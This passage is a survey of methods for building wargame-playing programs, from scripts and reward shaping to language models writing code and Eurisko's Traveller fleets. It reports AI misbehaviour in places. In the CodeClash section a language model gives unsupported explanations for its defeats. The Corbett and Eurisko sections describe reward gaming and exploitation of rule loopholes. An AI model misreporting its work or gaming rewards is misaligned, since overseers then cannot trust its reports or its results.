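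A network that only copies expert play is fragile. Suppose it gives the expert's order 95% of the time. A ten-turn game with six units needs 60 orders, so the network matches the expert throughout in only about 5% of games (0.95^60). After a deviation, it may be in a position that experts rarely reach, where it has little to copy. Further training by self-play can correct this, because the program then practises from the positions its own mistakes lead to. For most wargames, the bigger obstacle is a lack of records. StarCraft II has a huge number of recorded games, but people may play a professional scenario only a few times.

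Two programs for Generals.io suggest that a head start can reduce training time. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025) describes an agent that began with supervised training and continued with self-play and an extra hand-designed reward. After 36 hours on one graphics processor, it reached the top 0.003% of the human ranking. The 2026 agent had no such head start and used about 19 times as much processor time. It was also stronger and had a different design, so the head start doesn't account for the whole difference in processor time.

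An expert can also supply only the opening set-up. If Red can start in any of the 2,193,360 arrangements from the earlier example, ten good ones from an expert leave the program with much less to explore. Under fog of war, though, an opponent who learns the list has only ten possibilities to consider, and a single scouting report may reveal which one Red chose. Experts can also be wrong about what works, and a list of their Stratego set-ups might well have left out the corners where Ataraxos often placed its Flag.

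Hand-written *playouts* put human knowledge into the part of Monte Carlo tree search where the program plays a position out to the end. Cazenave (2025), in *Monte Carlo Permutation Search*, gives an example in a small asymmetric wargame on hexes, where Red tries to enter Blue's base and Blue tries to stop it. Purely random playouts would have units wandering about. Instead, the program picks each Red move with probability proportional to

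1 + 2 × (reduction in distance to Blue's base)

where a move that gets no closer has a weight of 1, and one that enters the base has a weight of 100. Blue's moves have similar weights, based on the distance to the nearest Red unit. If a Red unit has two moves that bring it one step closer and four that don't, it moves closer with probability 6/10 instead of 2/6. This takes very little knowledge, and no move is ruled out. But Cazenave used the game to compare two search methods, not to measure what the weights contribute, and someone had to write a different rule for each side.

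### Hand-designed rewards and scripted purchases

OpenAI Five learned by self-play without human games, but its developers still supplied some knowledge. They rewarded it for intermediate achievements, such as earning gold, gaining experience and destroying enemy buildings. They also scripted the order in which the heroes bought items and learned abilities, and the behavior of the courier that delivers the items. OpenAI thought the program could eventually play better if it learned these choices too, but it beat the world champions without learning them.

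Intermediate rewards can mislead a program, as the points for the town and the hill did earlier. *Potential-based shaping*, which Straka and Schmid used for their 2025 agent, avoids one form of this problem. The programmer writes a function Φ that scores each state, and the program receives

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where r is the original reward, s and s′ are the states before and after the move, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose Φ is −0.05 times the distance from the town to the nearest Blue unit, and γ = 1. Moving from six hexes away to four earns −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, and moving back costs 0.1. With a plain bonus of 0.05 per hex of progress and no charge for retreating, Blue could walk back and forth and collect 0.5 over ten turns.

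In the sum over a whole game, the intermediate values of Φ cancel out. If Φ is zero at the end, only −Φ for the starting position remains, and that is the same whatever Blue does. The shaping can therefore make learning faster or slower, but it can't change which strategy is best, however badly the programmer chose Φ.

Other hand-designed rewards have no such guarantee. *Gym-μRTS* reports that some MicroRTS agents earned nearly the same total intermediate reward but had drastically different win-loss records. One remedy is to phase out the intermediate rewards, as Goodfriend did with RAISocketAI, another MicroRTS program. Early in training, it learned mainly from rewards for actions such as building units, with larger rewards for more expensive units. By the end, it learned mainly from winning and losing.

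### The MicroRTS competitions

Scripted, searching and learning programs play against each other in the MicroRTS competitions, which take place nearly every year. *The First MicroRTS Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Ontañón, Barriga and colleagues, 2018) describes the first, held in 2017. The organisers wanted entrants to work on research problems without the heavy engineering that StarCraft requires, so they gave everyone a forward model that runs quickly. Goodfriend reports that scripted programs dominated the first five competitions, even though the fast model should have favoured search. One of these programs was CoacAI, the rule-based winner in 2020.

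*microPhantom* (2020), a paper on another entry, criticizes competitions because they can encourage hard-coded programs tailored to win instead of new techniques. Its developers hoped the tracks with hidden units and chance events would push entrants beyond such programs. The MicroRTS AI competition has since dropped both tracks for lack of interest. In 2025 every track was deterministic, and the main one showed the whole map. The competition therefore no longer tests hidden information and chance, two of the main difficulties of wargames.

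In 2023, RAISocketAI became the first program trained by deep reinforcement learning to win the competition. Its seven networks took 70 days of graphics-processor time to train. After Goodfriend first trained it by self-play, it won 91% of its games against a standard set of opponents but only 20% against CoacAI. He then trained it directly against CoacAI and Mayari, the 2021 winner, until it beat each about 90% of the time. He also trained separate networks for three of the eight maps that the organisers had published in advance. On one of these maps, the win rate rose from below 10% to over 90%.

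So the winner that learned to play still relied on hand-written opponents and hand-designed rewards. On the largest maps, where Goodfriend had less time to train, his networks never beat CoacAI or Mayari. The rules also handicap neural networks somewhat, because a program has only 100 milliseconds per move and may have to run without a graphics processor. In later work, Goodfriend found that a network could become competitive with less computation if it first imitated experts, which in this case were programs entered in earlier competitions. It then needed no intermediate rewards.

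The 2024 winner, TMA ("tactical manager AI"), was apparently not a learned program, but its win doesn't mean scripts had overtaken learning again. Leenders and colleagues rank RAISocketAI first and TMA second among the programs they used as opponents. Their own two networks, both trained against TMA, won 100% and 95% of their test games against it. TMA may well beat opponents it has never met, but a learning program that can practise against it learns to beat it.

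## Language models as a source of wargame knowledge

Hand-written rules, scripts and plans need someone who knows the game. A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict text, including military doctrine, histories of battles and wargame rulebooks. *CivRealm* (2024), which tests agents in an open-source relative of *Civilization*, lists knowledge of history and warfare among the advantages of such models and treats it as making them more like human players. The idea of taking strategy from text dates back to at least 2011, when a program combined tree search with the manual for *Civilization II* (*Terra Nova*, 2025).

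A language model could replace the expert by choosing orders itself, by proposing plans that a search or simulation then checks, or by writing the scripts and evaluation functions that a conventional program runs. None of the experiments below used the strongest models of late 2026, so they are better evidence of the mistakes models make than of how well the best models now play.

### Exam scores from a wargame platform

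*WGSR-Bench* draws on MiaoSuan, a platform where people and programs play wargames on a hex map. The platform has stored more than 400,000 games. The benchmark has 1,208 questions in three sets. For comparison, about 150 people, from beginners to national-level players and military instructors, answered them.

| Question set | Questions | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the situation on the map | 424 | Doubao-v1: 58.2 | 79.9 |
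| Judging the opponent | 420 | DeepSeek R1: 49.1 | 77.9 to 85.7, depending on the group |
| Making plans | 364 | GPT-4.1: 60.0 | average 45.0, expert 80.7, elite 92.3 |

The models were fairly good at judging where units stood relative to each other. Doubao-v1 scored 71.3 on this, compared with 80.1 for people. They were much worse at assessing the whole situation, where the best model scored 37.5 and people scored 85.9. Some questions in the second set describe an opponent's attitude to risk and ask what it will do next. When the opponent liked risk, DeepSeek R1 scored 31.1, while every human group scored at least 80.

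GPT-4.1's plans scored higher than the average volunteer's, but another language model graded them, partly for clarity and for following accepted principles. A clear plan that follows those principles can still lose the game.

*WGSR-Bench* also tested an agent in actual games. A language model from Zhipu set the objectives, and hand-written functions carried them out. Over 16 scenarios against the platform's demonstration programs, the agent won an average of 63% of its games as Red and 19% as Blue. In one scenario it won every game as Red and none as Blue, but two equally bad players would get the same result if the scenario always favoured Red. *WGSR-Bench* also didn't compare the language model with a simpler way of setting objectives, so it's unclear how much the model contributed.

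These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The more lasting lesson is that a good exam score is not the same as a good win rate, and most of this benchmark measures exam performance.

### Choosing orders directly

In *Beyond Scaling*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had newer models play each other in STAR, a wargame in which both sides have the same forces on a 15 by 15 hex map with terrain and fog of war. With unlimited time to think, Kimi-K2-Thinking won all its games, while the version of the same model that answers without long reasoning won 14%. Under time pressure, the reasoning version won 21% and the other version won 34%. The untimed result matters more for a turn-based wargame.

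The better models also showed some tactical sense. One pulled a badly damaged archer unit back and moved infantry forward to cover it, and another concentrated three units on one valuable target instead of the nearest ones. But the models played only each other, so the results don't show whether any of them could beat a decent set of hand-written rules.

The four text-only models that Li and colleagues examined in detail struggled to give legal orders. Between 19% and 32% of their commands to the game failed, and spatial mistakes, such as misjudging a distance, caused between 19% and 34% of those failures. If each command has an independent 32% chance of failing, a player who gives one command to each of six units has only about a 10% chance of completing a turn without a failure (0.68^6). A model can try again, but that takes time, and it may have planned the other units' moves around the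 one that failed.

A language model can avoid illegal moves by writing code to check them. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) note that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition came from illegal moves. They had the same model write code that checks whether a move is legal, and revise it whenever it proved wrong in play. After an average of 14.5 rounds of revision, the code allowed only legal moves in all 145 games they tried. In 16 two-player games, Flash with this code won 56% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%.

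Legal moves can still be terrible ones. Lucca (2026), in *Legal Is Not Good*, wrote a new hex strategy game, *hexfolk*, so that no model could have seen it in training. It has no fog of war, and combat uses no dice. Two small models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, gave invalid answers 98% of the time when they could write their orders freely. Many of these orders tried to train a unit in an occupied city, which the prompt said was impossible. When the models had to pick from a numbered list of legal actions, all their moves were valid, and they still did worse than a player choosing at random:

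| Player choosing from legal actions | Wins against random play | Wins against a few hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 0% |
| Gemini-decision | 80% | 0% |
| Nimble-decision | 100% | 40% |
| Conventional search | 100% | 95% |

The hand-written player follows a short priority list: capture a city if possible, otherwise make a winning attack, otherwise garrison cities, and so on. The last two models in the table are a newer kind that returns a probability for each option instead of text. Nimble-decision won 40% of its 50 games against the hand-written player, lost 54% and drew 6%, a gap too small to show which is stronger. Conventional search beat every other reference player while taking about 60 milliseconds per move.

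Two of the small models struggled partly because they gave orders to too few units. They averaged 0.9 and 0.4 actions before ending their turn, while the random player averaged 2.8, and they often left units at home. That can't be the whole explanation, because another small model averaged 2.7 actions per turn and still didn't beat random play.

*RuleSmith* (2026) reports the opposite result in a different strategy game, where models of 8 billion and 2 billion parameters won every game against a random player. The models' prompts included strategy guidance, which may explain the different result, but the games and models differ too. If the guidance is the reason, people were still supplying the knowledge.

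Large games are also harder for a language model to keep track of. *SAGA* describes agents for FreeCiv whose prompts contain the entire game state, which takes more than 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at every step late in a game. The few facts that matter for a decision are then hard to pick out. A wargame with hundreds of counters would presumably have the same problem. A program can reduce it by giving the model a summary, but someone has to decide what goes into the summary, and so must again judge what matters in the game.

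### Plans for a simulator to check

A bad plan does less harm if a program can test it before using it. Suppose a language model proposes 20 plans for Blue and the program plays each one 100 times in a forward model. That takes 2,000 games, far fewer than training by self-play requires. The program can discard the plans that lose, so the language model only has to produce one good plan among the 20.

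*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype that gives some idea of what checking a plan involves. The prototype contains no language model. It copies a squad leader's plan from the Army's planning software into a combat simulator and plays it out. This worked for a squad following a planned route, and Corbett expects the simulator to give useful estimates of movement times, firing ranges and casualties. But the simulated soldiers can't take cover in buildings, send scouts ahead or call in artillery, so the simulator can't fairly test a plan that depends on any of these.

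Corbett also tried to generate plans by reinforcement learning. A squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of similar size in a mock village. Five versions of the training ran for 2.6 to 3.8 hours each on a single desktop computer, within the six-hour limit Corbett had set as realistic for a squad leader. None of them taught the squad to destroy the enemy. The squad killed no enemies in four versions and an average of one per game in the fifth.

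Corbett attributes this to training settling too early on a mediocre route. The published rewards suggest that the squad may instead have learned to approach the enemy very slowly. Destroying the enemy squad ends the game and earns 5 points, plus 0.45 for each soldier killed, or 9.5 in total for ten soldiers. Each decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy earns 0.002 points, so a game of 5,000 decisions could earn up to 10 points without a shot. The best-scoring version averaged 8.66 points with no deaths on either side, and without deaths the approach bonus is the only listed reward that could have produced a positive score.

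Corbett proposes two untested ways to start training from the leader's own plan. One would imitate the plan, and the other would copy its more successful actions and then try to improve on them. A language model could supply the starting plan instead, but AGAMOTTO provides no evidence on whether a model's plans would be good enough.

### Writing the program instead

A search may need to score thousands of positions per move, and a language model is too slow for that. In Lucca's tests, models running on a local computer took about 1.3 seconds per decision, so 10,000 decisions would take 3.6 hours. But code that a model writes once can run as fast as any other code. The 2024 survey *Large Language Models and Games* suggested that having a model write programs might use its knowledge more efficiently than asking it for each action.

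Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, tested an ambitious version of this. Their method works as follows:

1. The program plays five games at random and records them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the rules and the records and writes a forward model as code.
3. The program checks the code against the recorded games and sends any errors back to the model to fix.
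4. For games with hidden information, the model also writes a function that guesses what has happened out of sight.
5. The model can write several evaluation functions, and a tournament between them picks the best.
6. Monte Carlo tree search uses all this code to choose moves, with 1,000 simulations per move.

This program matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games, including new games the researchers invented. In the five games without hidden information, it played about as well as the same search using the real rules.

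Most of this success comes from the model's programming ability rather than expertise in wargames. The model translates the rules into code, and the search finds the good moves. Only the evaluation functions require judgement about good play. Among the games with hidden information, they clearly helped in a bargaining game but made no noticeable difference in the others.

Complicated rules also caused errors. The model's code for gin rummy, a card game whose scoring has several stages, still got more than a fifth of the test moves wrong after 500 attempts to fix it. Combat in a commercial wargame can involve terrain, stacking, retreats and supply, so it could well cause similar errors, although newer models may do better.

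Code can also pass its tests and still be wrong where it matters. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, used a small battle game with a tie-break based on the material each side has left. The tie-break decides about half of the games between competent players but only 2.5% of random ones. A forward model without this rule passed a test on random games with a perfect score. A search using it then won 40.4% of its games, compared with 49.5% for the same search with the correct rules. The expected harm from such a gap is

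harm = c × (1 − r)^N

where *c* is the loss in win rate if the rule is missing, *r* is the chance that a random game triggers it, and *N* is the number of test games. Here c = 0.091 and r = 0.025. With five test games, the chance of missing the rule is 88% and the expected harm is 8 percentage points. With 100 test games, they are 8% and 0.7 points.

The models wrote correct code for the rules in the description but failed to work out the omitted rule from recorded games, even with more examples. A complete rulebook is therefore more useful than many recorded games, which makes language models better suited to board wargames than to old computer games whose rules exist only in their code.

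Language models can also write the entire program that plays a game. Lou and colleagues tested this on 16 one-player games, and the programs scored slightly higher on average than GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning (0.870 against 0.844). They did not test it on two-player games, where a program has to reason about an opponent.

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on competitive games. The models wrote programs for six games, including poker and battles between robots, and revised them after each round. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not win a single round against a human expert's program. In a later test, models tried to climb two rankings of human-written programs, and none reached the top of either.

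The models' habits explain some of this. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 tested their changes in at least half of the rounds. In 17% of rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an unsupported explanation for a defeat. It won 71% of rounds overall, but after losing a round, it won the next less than a third of the time. A better procedure can fix some of these faults. In *PolicyEvolve* (2025), a model rewrites a program until it wins more than 60% of its games against a pool of earlier programs. The new version then joins the pool.

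### Hidden enemies and predictable play

There is less evidence about how well language models can infer where hidden enemies are. STAR has fog of war, but Li and colleagues didn't measure how well the models predicted the positions of unseen units. Lehrach and colleagues had a model write functions that are closer to what a wargame program needs. These functions produce a history that fits what the player has seen, but with no guarantee that likely histories come up more often than unlikely ones. In the small wargame, such a function could correctly rule out Red units in hexes that Blue has searched, but place a unit in the town too rarely, given that most Red players keep one there.

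Even a function that only rules out the impossible is hard to test. Aguilar Martín wrote a faulty one by hand for a tiny game called Beacon. It passed all 8,156 checks from random games, but the program using it lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game by a competent player exposed the fault. This proves that such errors can escape testing, but it doesn't show that language models often make them. It would make sense for tests of wargame code to include games by good players from the start.

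Good play under fog of war also requires choosing actions at random in the right proportions, and the documented failure to do this is in small models. In *hexfolk*, one version of Llama picked the first action on its list 66% of the time, when choosing evenly would have given 27%. The bias toward the first position remained when Lucca shuffled the list. In the earlier game of the two passes, this bias would make Blue's mix of attacks depend on which pass was listed first. Shuffling the options would make Blue attack each pass half the time, which is also the wrong mix.

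Larger models may be predictable in other ways. An opponent with access to the same model could give it Blue's likely view of the map and see what it orders, though none of these experiments tested this. Scripts written by a model are fixed once the game starts, so an opponent can study them like any other scripts. In *RevengeBench* (2026), a model pits specially designed opponents against an unknown program and tries to reconstruct the program's code. In CodeClash, seeing the opponent's code helped some models but not others. GPT-5's share of rounds won rose by 7.8 percentage points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 5.5. But an opponent who has worked out one program may have to start again with the next, because GPT-5's programs for the same game and opponent had little code in common from one tournament to another.

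## The argument for human-crafted knowledge and what it costs

Building knowledge into a wargame program needs a justification, because the strongest programs for Stratego and Generals.io learned without expert games or hand-written tactics. The argument for doing it makes five separate claims:

1. Simulated games are too slow or expensive for a program to learn from scratch.
2. Scenarios change faster than anyone can retrain a program.
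3. Users want an opponent that fights as a particular army or navy would, not just one that wins.
4. People can read rules and correct them.
5. At the same budget, a program with built-in knowledge plays better.

Better learning methods could refute the claims about simulation, changing scenarios and budgets, because these are about playing strength. The claim about fighting like a real force is about the program's purpose, so it can't be refuted by a win rate. Readable rules matter for both playing strength and purpose, since they help a programmer find mistakes and help a user decide whether to trust the program.

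### Are simulated games too expensive?

The cost of self-play training depends mostly on the game engine. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) stress in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* that Ataraxos cost only a few thousand dollars to train, but they had a very fast simulator. Suppose a processor core rents for $0.03 an hour and a three-hour wargame needs one core. The table shows the price of 163 million games, the number Ataraxos played.

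| Engine speed | Price of the games |
|---|---|
| Real time | $14.7 million |
| 60 times real time | $245,000 |
| 10,000 times real time | $1,500 |

Running the games on the middle engine costs about as much as employing an expert for a year, so hand-written rules are a sensible alternative. The fastest engine reduces the cost to less than that of a week of the expert's time. These figures exclude the cost of running the networks, and a large wargame with fog of war could need far more games than Stratego did.

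A US research solicitation on military planning, reposted by G2Xchange, raises a different objection, that standard machine learning needs huge labelled datasets, which don't exist for future conflicts. That is a problem for imitation learning, but self-play produces its own data from the rules. NSIN (2021), a Pentagon innovation program, reports that teams in an Air Force challenge built competent players for *Command: Modern Operations* that needed little or no training data. This is a sponsor's description, so it is weak evidence of how well those players performed.

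### Do scenarios change too fast?

Whether retraining can keep up depends on how long each scenario stays in use. The Generals.io agent took seven days to train. A staff that spends months on one scenario could wait that long, but retraining would be too slow if an umpire changed Blue's objective partway through a day of play.

Hand-written knowledge also goes out of date when the scenario changes. Each order card in *Carriers at War* belonged to one scenario, so someone had to write new cards for the next. Search adapts more easily than hand-written knowledge or a trained policy, and Goodman and colleagues recommend considering planning methods partly because they produce intelligent behaviour "out of the box", with no training. Changing scenarios are therefore a reason to prefer search to a trained policy, but not in themselves a reason to add human knowledge. They become one when the engine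 is slow and the action space is large, because search then needs scripts or a trained network to narrow its options, and there may be no time to train the network.

### Opponents that follow doctrine

*Doctrine* is a force's official guidance on how to fight. An officer who trains against a program that wins with tactics no real enemy would use may learn the wrong lessons. NTSA's *Marine Wargames Blending AI with Human Thinking* (2023) quotes a developer, Mainz, who wants a human to supply the initial strategy and rejects "some black box AI" that tells users how to win.

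Equipment tests give a more precise reason to control doctrine. Goodman and colleagues describe wargames that compare two pieces of equipment, ideally with the doctrine unchanged as well as with new doctrine. Suppose Blue's win rates with two rifles are as follows:

| | Old doctrine | New doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Old rifle | 40% | 50% |
| New rifle | 45% | 65% |

The new rifle adds 5 percentage points if soldiers keep fighting as they do now, and 15 if they also change their tactics. A program that always looks for the best tactics would use the new tactics with both rifles and find only the 15-point gain.

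But a program can follow doctrine without hand-written tactics. Earlier, regularisation rewarded a program for staying close to random play, and it can equally reward staying close to doctrine. Let d(a) be the probability that doctrine gives to action *a*, Q(a) its average result, and *w* the weight on following doctrine. If the penalty is *w* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, the best probabilities are proportional to

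d(a) · exp(Q(a) / w)

Suppose doctrine prescribes a frontal attack 90% of the time and a flank attack 10%, and the flank attack scores 0.2 more on average. The program then attacks the flank 12% of the time with w = 1, 45% with w = 0.1 and 86% with w = 0.05. If doctrine gives an action zero probability, the program never takes it.

Someone still has to supply d(a), from manuals, experts or recorded games. The demand for realistic opponents is therefore a lasting reason to put in knowledge of how a force fights, but not necessarily knowledge of how to win. This reason doesn't apply to every wargame. Goodman and colleagues list discovering new tactics for existing equipment as one purpose, and tying the program to doctrine defeats it.

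### Rules that people can read

"Black box" solutions are also hard for commanders to trust, interpret or certify, according to the solicitation on military planning. A short rule such as "attack at odds of 3 to 1 or better" doesn't have this problem. A programmer can change the 3 to a 2 and know which decisions will change first. Correcting one recurring mistake in a network usually takes more training, which may also change its other decisions.

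This advantage shrinks as the number of rules grows. Fifty rules form 1,225 pairs, and any pair can interact badly even if each rule is sensible. The Wesnoth developer could read every line of the code but still did not foresee that their caution setting would stop the AI from attacking.

Goodman and colleagues consider explanations desirable rather than essential. They suggest showing users the simulated continuations behind a decision, which a search program can do even if a network scores the positions. A commander can then see that the program predicts a flank attack will take the town in three turns, but not why the network scores the resulting position highly. This may be enough for a training opponent. The case for readable rules is much stronger if users must certify in advance how a program will behave.

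### Equal budgets

The claim about equal budgets has good support when budgets are small. Black and Darken's program with scripts scored far higher than a network that ordered units directly, and scripted programs dominated the early MicroRTS competitions. Goodman and colleagues expect scripts to speed up learning or planning by orders of magnitude, but also to reduce flexibility.

Such comparisons usually count the cost of computing but not the hours people spent writing the scripts. Suppose scripts cut the cost of a training run from $20,000 to $200 but take an expert a month to write, at a cost of $15,000. The scripts then save $4,800. If the run without scripts costs only $10,000, using them costs $5,200 more. As training gets cheaper, an expert's time is worth less to a developer who only wants a strong player.

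### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the most influential argument against built-in knowledge. Rich Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, argues from 70 years of AI research that the most effective methods are general ones that can use more computation, mainly search and learning. He says researchers work as if the available computation were constant, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

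Sutton accepts that knowledge helps in the short run, but he argues that it later stops helping and can then hold a program back. He therefore expects scripts to win at a fixed budget, so experiments with that result are not evidence against him. Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, illustrates his point about scarce computation. Its author reported that general methods such as generate-and-test rarely produced anything useful in it, and that devising a specific rule for a new situation was usually more efficient, which was sensible advice given the computers of the time.

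How long the advantage of built-in knowledge lasts depends on its size and on how fast learning gets cheaper. If the price of computation halves every two years, a tenfold saving from scripts disappears in about 7 years, and a hundredfold saving in about 13. Better methods can lower the cost of learning much faster. Training Ataraxos cost about 1/500 as much as training DeepNash had three years earlier, with DeepNash's computing priced at 2025 rates. A drop of that size would have taken about 18 years at one halving every two years.

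The best reply is that the argument assumes fast simulation and a fixed goal. Cheaper computation produces a stronger player only if the program can use it to play more games, and an engine that runs at little more than real time doesn't allow that. A scenario used for one season may also be retired before a program learns to play it well. But developers can rewrite engines, as Straka and colleagues did for Generals.io, so the objection about simulation weakens over time.

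The point about goals is more durable, because more computation brings a program closer to whatever its reward measures. If the reward counts only wins, training will make the program fight like a particular navy only by accident. The engine also contains human knowledge that self-play can't replace, such as the range of a missile. If that knowledge is wrong, a stronger learner is more likely to find a way to exploit the error.

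### Eurisko's fleets

Eurisko did this more than forty years ago. Douglas Lenat, then at Stanford, wrote it to discover *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, in fields as different as mathematics and chip design. His best-known test was *Trillion Credit Squadron*, part of the science-fiction game *Traveller*, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet and then fights with it. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that the design of the fleets decided most battles and tactics mattered little. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly 10 values each, which allows about 10^50 designs per ship, and a fleet could have 100 different ships.

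The program worked as follows:

1. Lenat typed in 146 concepts by hand, such as weapons, types of damage and the rules for a battle. He also supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one huge gun.
2. Eurisko changed the fleet, at first at random, and fought a simulated battle between two versions.
3. It compared the winner with the loser and formed several general rules, each of which could explain the result.
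4. It tested these rules against records of earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others.
5. It used the rules that held up to guide further changes.

*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) puts the total at some 10,000 battles, about 1/16,000 of the games Ataraxos played. Lenat also saved the program a great deal of work by reading its results after every 12 hours or so of running, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he understood and liked. He divided the credit for winning about 60/40 between himself and Eurisko, and wrote that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, and he spotted errors that would have wasted "inordinate amounts of time".

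Most entrants in the 1981 tournament had about 20 ships with huge guns and little armour, much like Lenat's starting fleet. The game's designers had also concluded from a mathematical model that about 20 giant ships was best. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Lenat gives the course of a typical battle:

| | Opponent's ships | Eurisko's ships |
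|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 96 |
| After 1 exchange of fire | 15 | 81 |
| After 2 | 11 | 70 |
| After 4 | 1 | 46 |

Eurisko lost 50 ships to destroy 19, but its fleet could absorb the losses. It also had a tiny unarmed ship that normal weapons could not hit. The idea came from a simulated battle in which one side's only survivor was a lifeboat that the enemy kept missing. In the final, Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could leave only this ship in the line, repair the others and in effect start the battle again. His opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

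The organisers then banned repairs during battle, among other changes. According to Johnson, they announced the final rules for 1982 only a week or so before the event, and Lenat said that in the first year this would not have left enough time to find a winning fleet. But many of Eurisko's general heuristics still worked, such as choosing a design that was nearly, but not quite, the most extreme. The new fleet consisted mostly of fast ships with no armour, and it won again. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stopped.

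Lenat admits that Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules rather than insights into naval warfare. For example, under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

This case doesn't clearly support either side of the argument about built-in knowledge. Eurisko needed Lenat's concepts and judgement, and he could correct its heuristics because they were readable. Yet the final fleet contradicted both his starting design and the usual wisdom among players. Lenat thinks the players had applied rules that hold in real life, while Eurisko had few preconceptions. Not all the human players missed the idea, though, since a similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981.

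The evidence is limited because it comes mainly from Lenat himself and each tournament had only six rounds. Hobbyists have since found Eurisko's source code in Stanford's archives and run the program again, according to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public archives*. Repeating the victory would be harder. A commenter on *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* asks how anyone could judge a new fleet without the other entrants' designs.

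A game designer can use an opponent like Eurisko to test a game, even if it is useless as a model of an enemy. Nextgov's *For the Military, Destroying the Earth in Games May Help to Save the Real World* (2020) describes *Gamebreaker*, a later project with a similar aim. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set out to build AI that can upset the internal logic of any strategy game, and the Department of Defense wanted to try it first on its own wargame simulations.

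### What built-in knowledge costs

Every new game needs more expert labour. Lenat's 146 concepts took about half a page each, or about 73 pages for one game, although many of them described the rules rather than good play. Knowledge written for one task may be useless for the next. Johnson describes an earlier program of Lenat's that used about a hundred small, cooperating "experts" to write software. It reproduced another researcher's program perfectly but couldn't do anything else, because Lenat had given each expert only the facts needed for that task.

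Opponents can also learn to exploit predictable play, and most scripts are predictable because their moves are fixed. In the earlier game of the two passes, if a Red script always guards the same pass, Blue can attack the other one. A fixed program can be less predictable if it randomises its moves, as Ataraxos does in Stratego. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* reports that Vincent de Boer, a three-time Stratego world champion, considered Ataraxos's fixed strategy a large handicap. Ataraxos still beat Niemeijer easily, partly because of this randomisation.

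The script author's understanding also limits what the program can do. Black and Darken cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that nobody can list the things that would not occur to them. Searching over scripts raises this limit somewhat, because the program may combine the scripts' orders in ways the author never considered.

A program built on doctrine may also fail to recognise an enemy's unfamiliar tactics. Suppose it assigns zero probability to hidden tanks being in a forest, because doctrine keeps them on roads. No amount of engine noise from the forest will raise that probability, since updating multiplies it and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. If the author had allowed a 1% chance, a noise 50 times as likely with tanks there as without them would raise it to 34%. Eurisko's opponents in 1981 had a similar gap, as their fleets were reasonable against each other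 but had nothing that could hit the tiny ship.

### The Mindgame tournament

A tournament now under way could provide better evidence from a professional wargame. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* that the US Marine Corps scheduled the tournament to run online from December 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027. Military personnel, government civilians and defence contractors could apply to play against an AI opponent in *Command Professional Edition*. The scenarios involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups. No results had appeared by December 5, 2026.

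The opponent comes from Strategy Robot, a company founded by Tuomas Sandholm, who also co-developed the Fog of War chess program Obscuro. According to Card Player, he started the company in early 2018 to apply the methods behind his poker program Libratus to military problems with hidden information. Mönch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme* reports that a Pentagon unit gave the company a $10 million contract in August 2018 for work on military simulations. The Marine Corps describes the Mindgame agent as "not a scripted computer opponent" and says it uses computational game theory, which suggests that it looks for strategies close to a Nash equilibrium.

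If the agent beats strong players in many games, that would be the best evidence so far that a program can handle most of the difficulties of wargames at once: many units, hidden enemies, chance and unequal sides. It would not by itself show that human knowledge is unnecessary, because an agent without a fixed playbook can still choose among hand-written orders or use a hand-written evaluation function. Testing the claim about equal budgets would require Strategy Robot to disclose what people built in and what the training cost.

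Marine Corps University uses mirrored matches in a separate competition, the Commandant's Cup. Two players meet in two simultaneous games, and each plays Blue in one and Red in the other. If Mindgame does the same, an unbalanced scenario can't decide the result. After 20 games, a 60% win rate could easily be luck, and it would take about 96 games for that rate to be two standard errors above an even score. The result also depends on the players' skill at *Command*, since volunteers may include both experts and near beginners. A program that can give orders every second also has an advantage over a person, but that advantage has little to do with planning.

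New scenarios would make the result more informative. If Strategy Robot trained its agent on the tournament scenarios beforehand, a win would be weak evidence that learning can handle change. A win on a scenario or objective new to the agent would make it much harder to defend the claim that scenarios change too fast for learning to keep up. A defeat would be harder to interpret, because it could result from too little training or a slow engine as easily as from a flaw in the method.

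Four months is also long enough for players to look for the agent's weaknesses and tell each other about them. If the agent does worse in March than in December against players of similar experience, its play is probably exploitable. The organisers could have some of these players face the game's ordinary scripted opponent too, which would show how much the new methods add.

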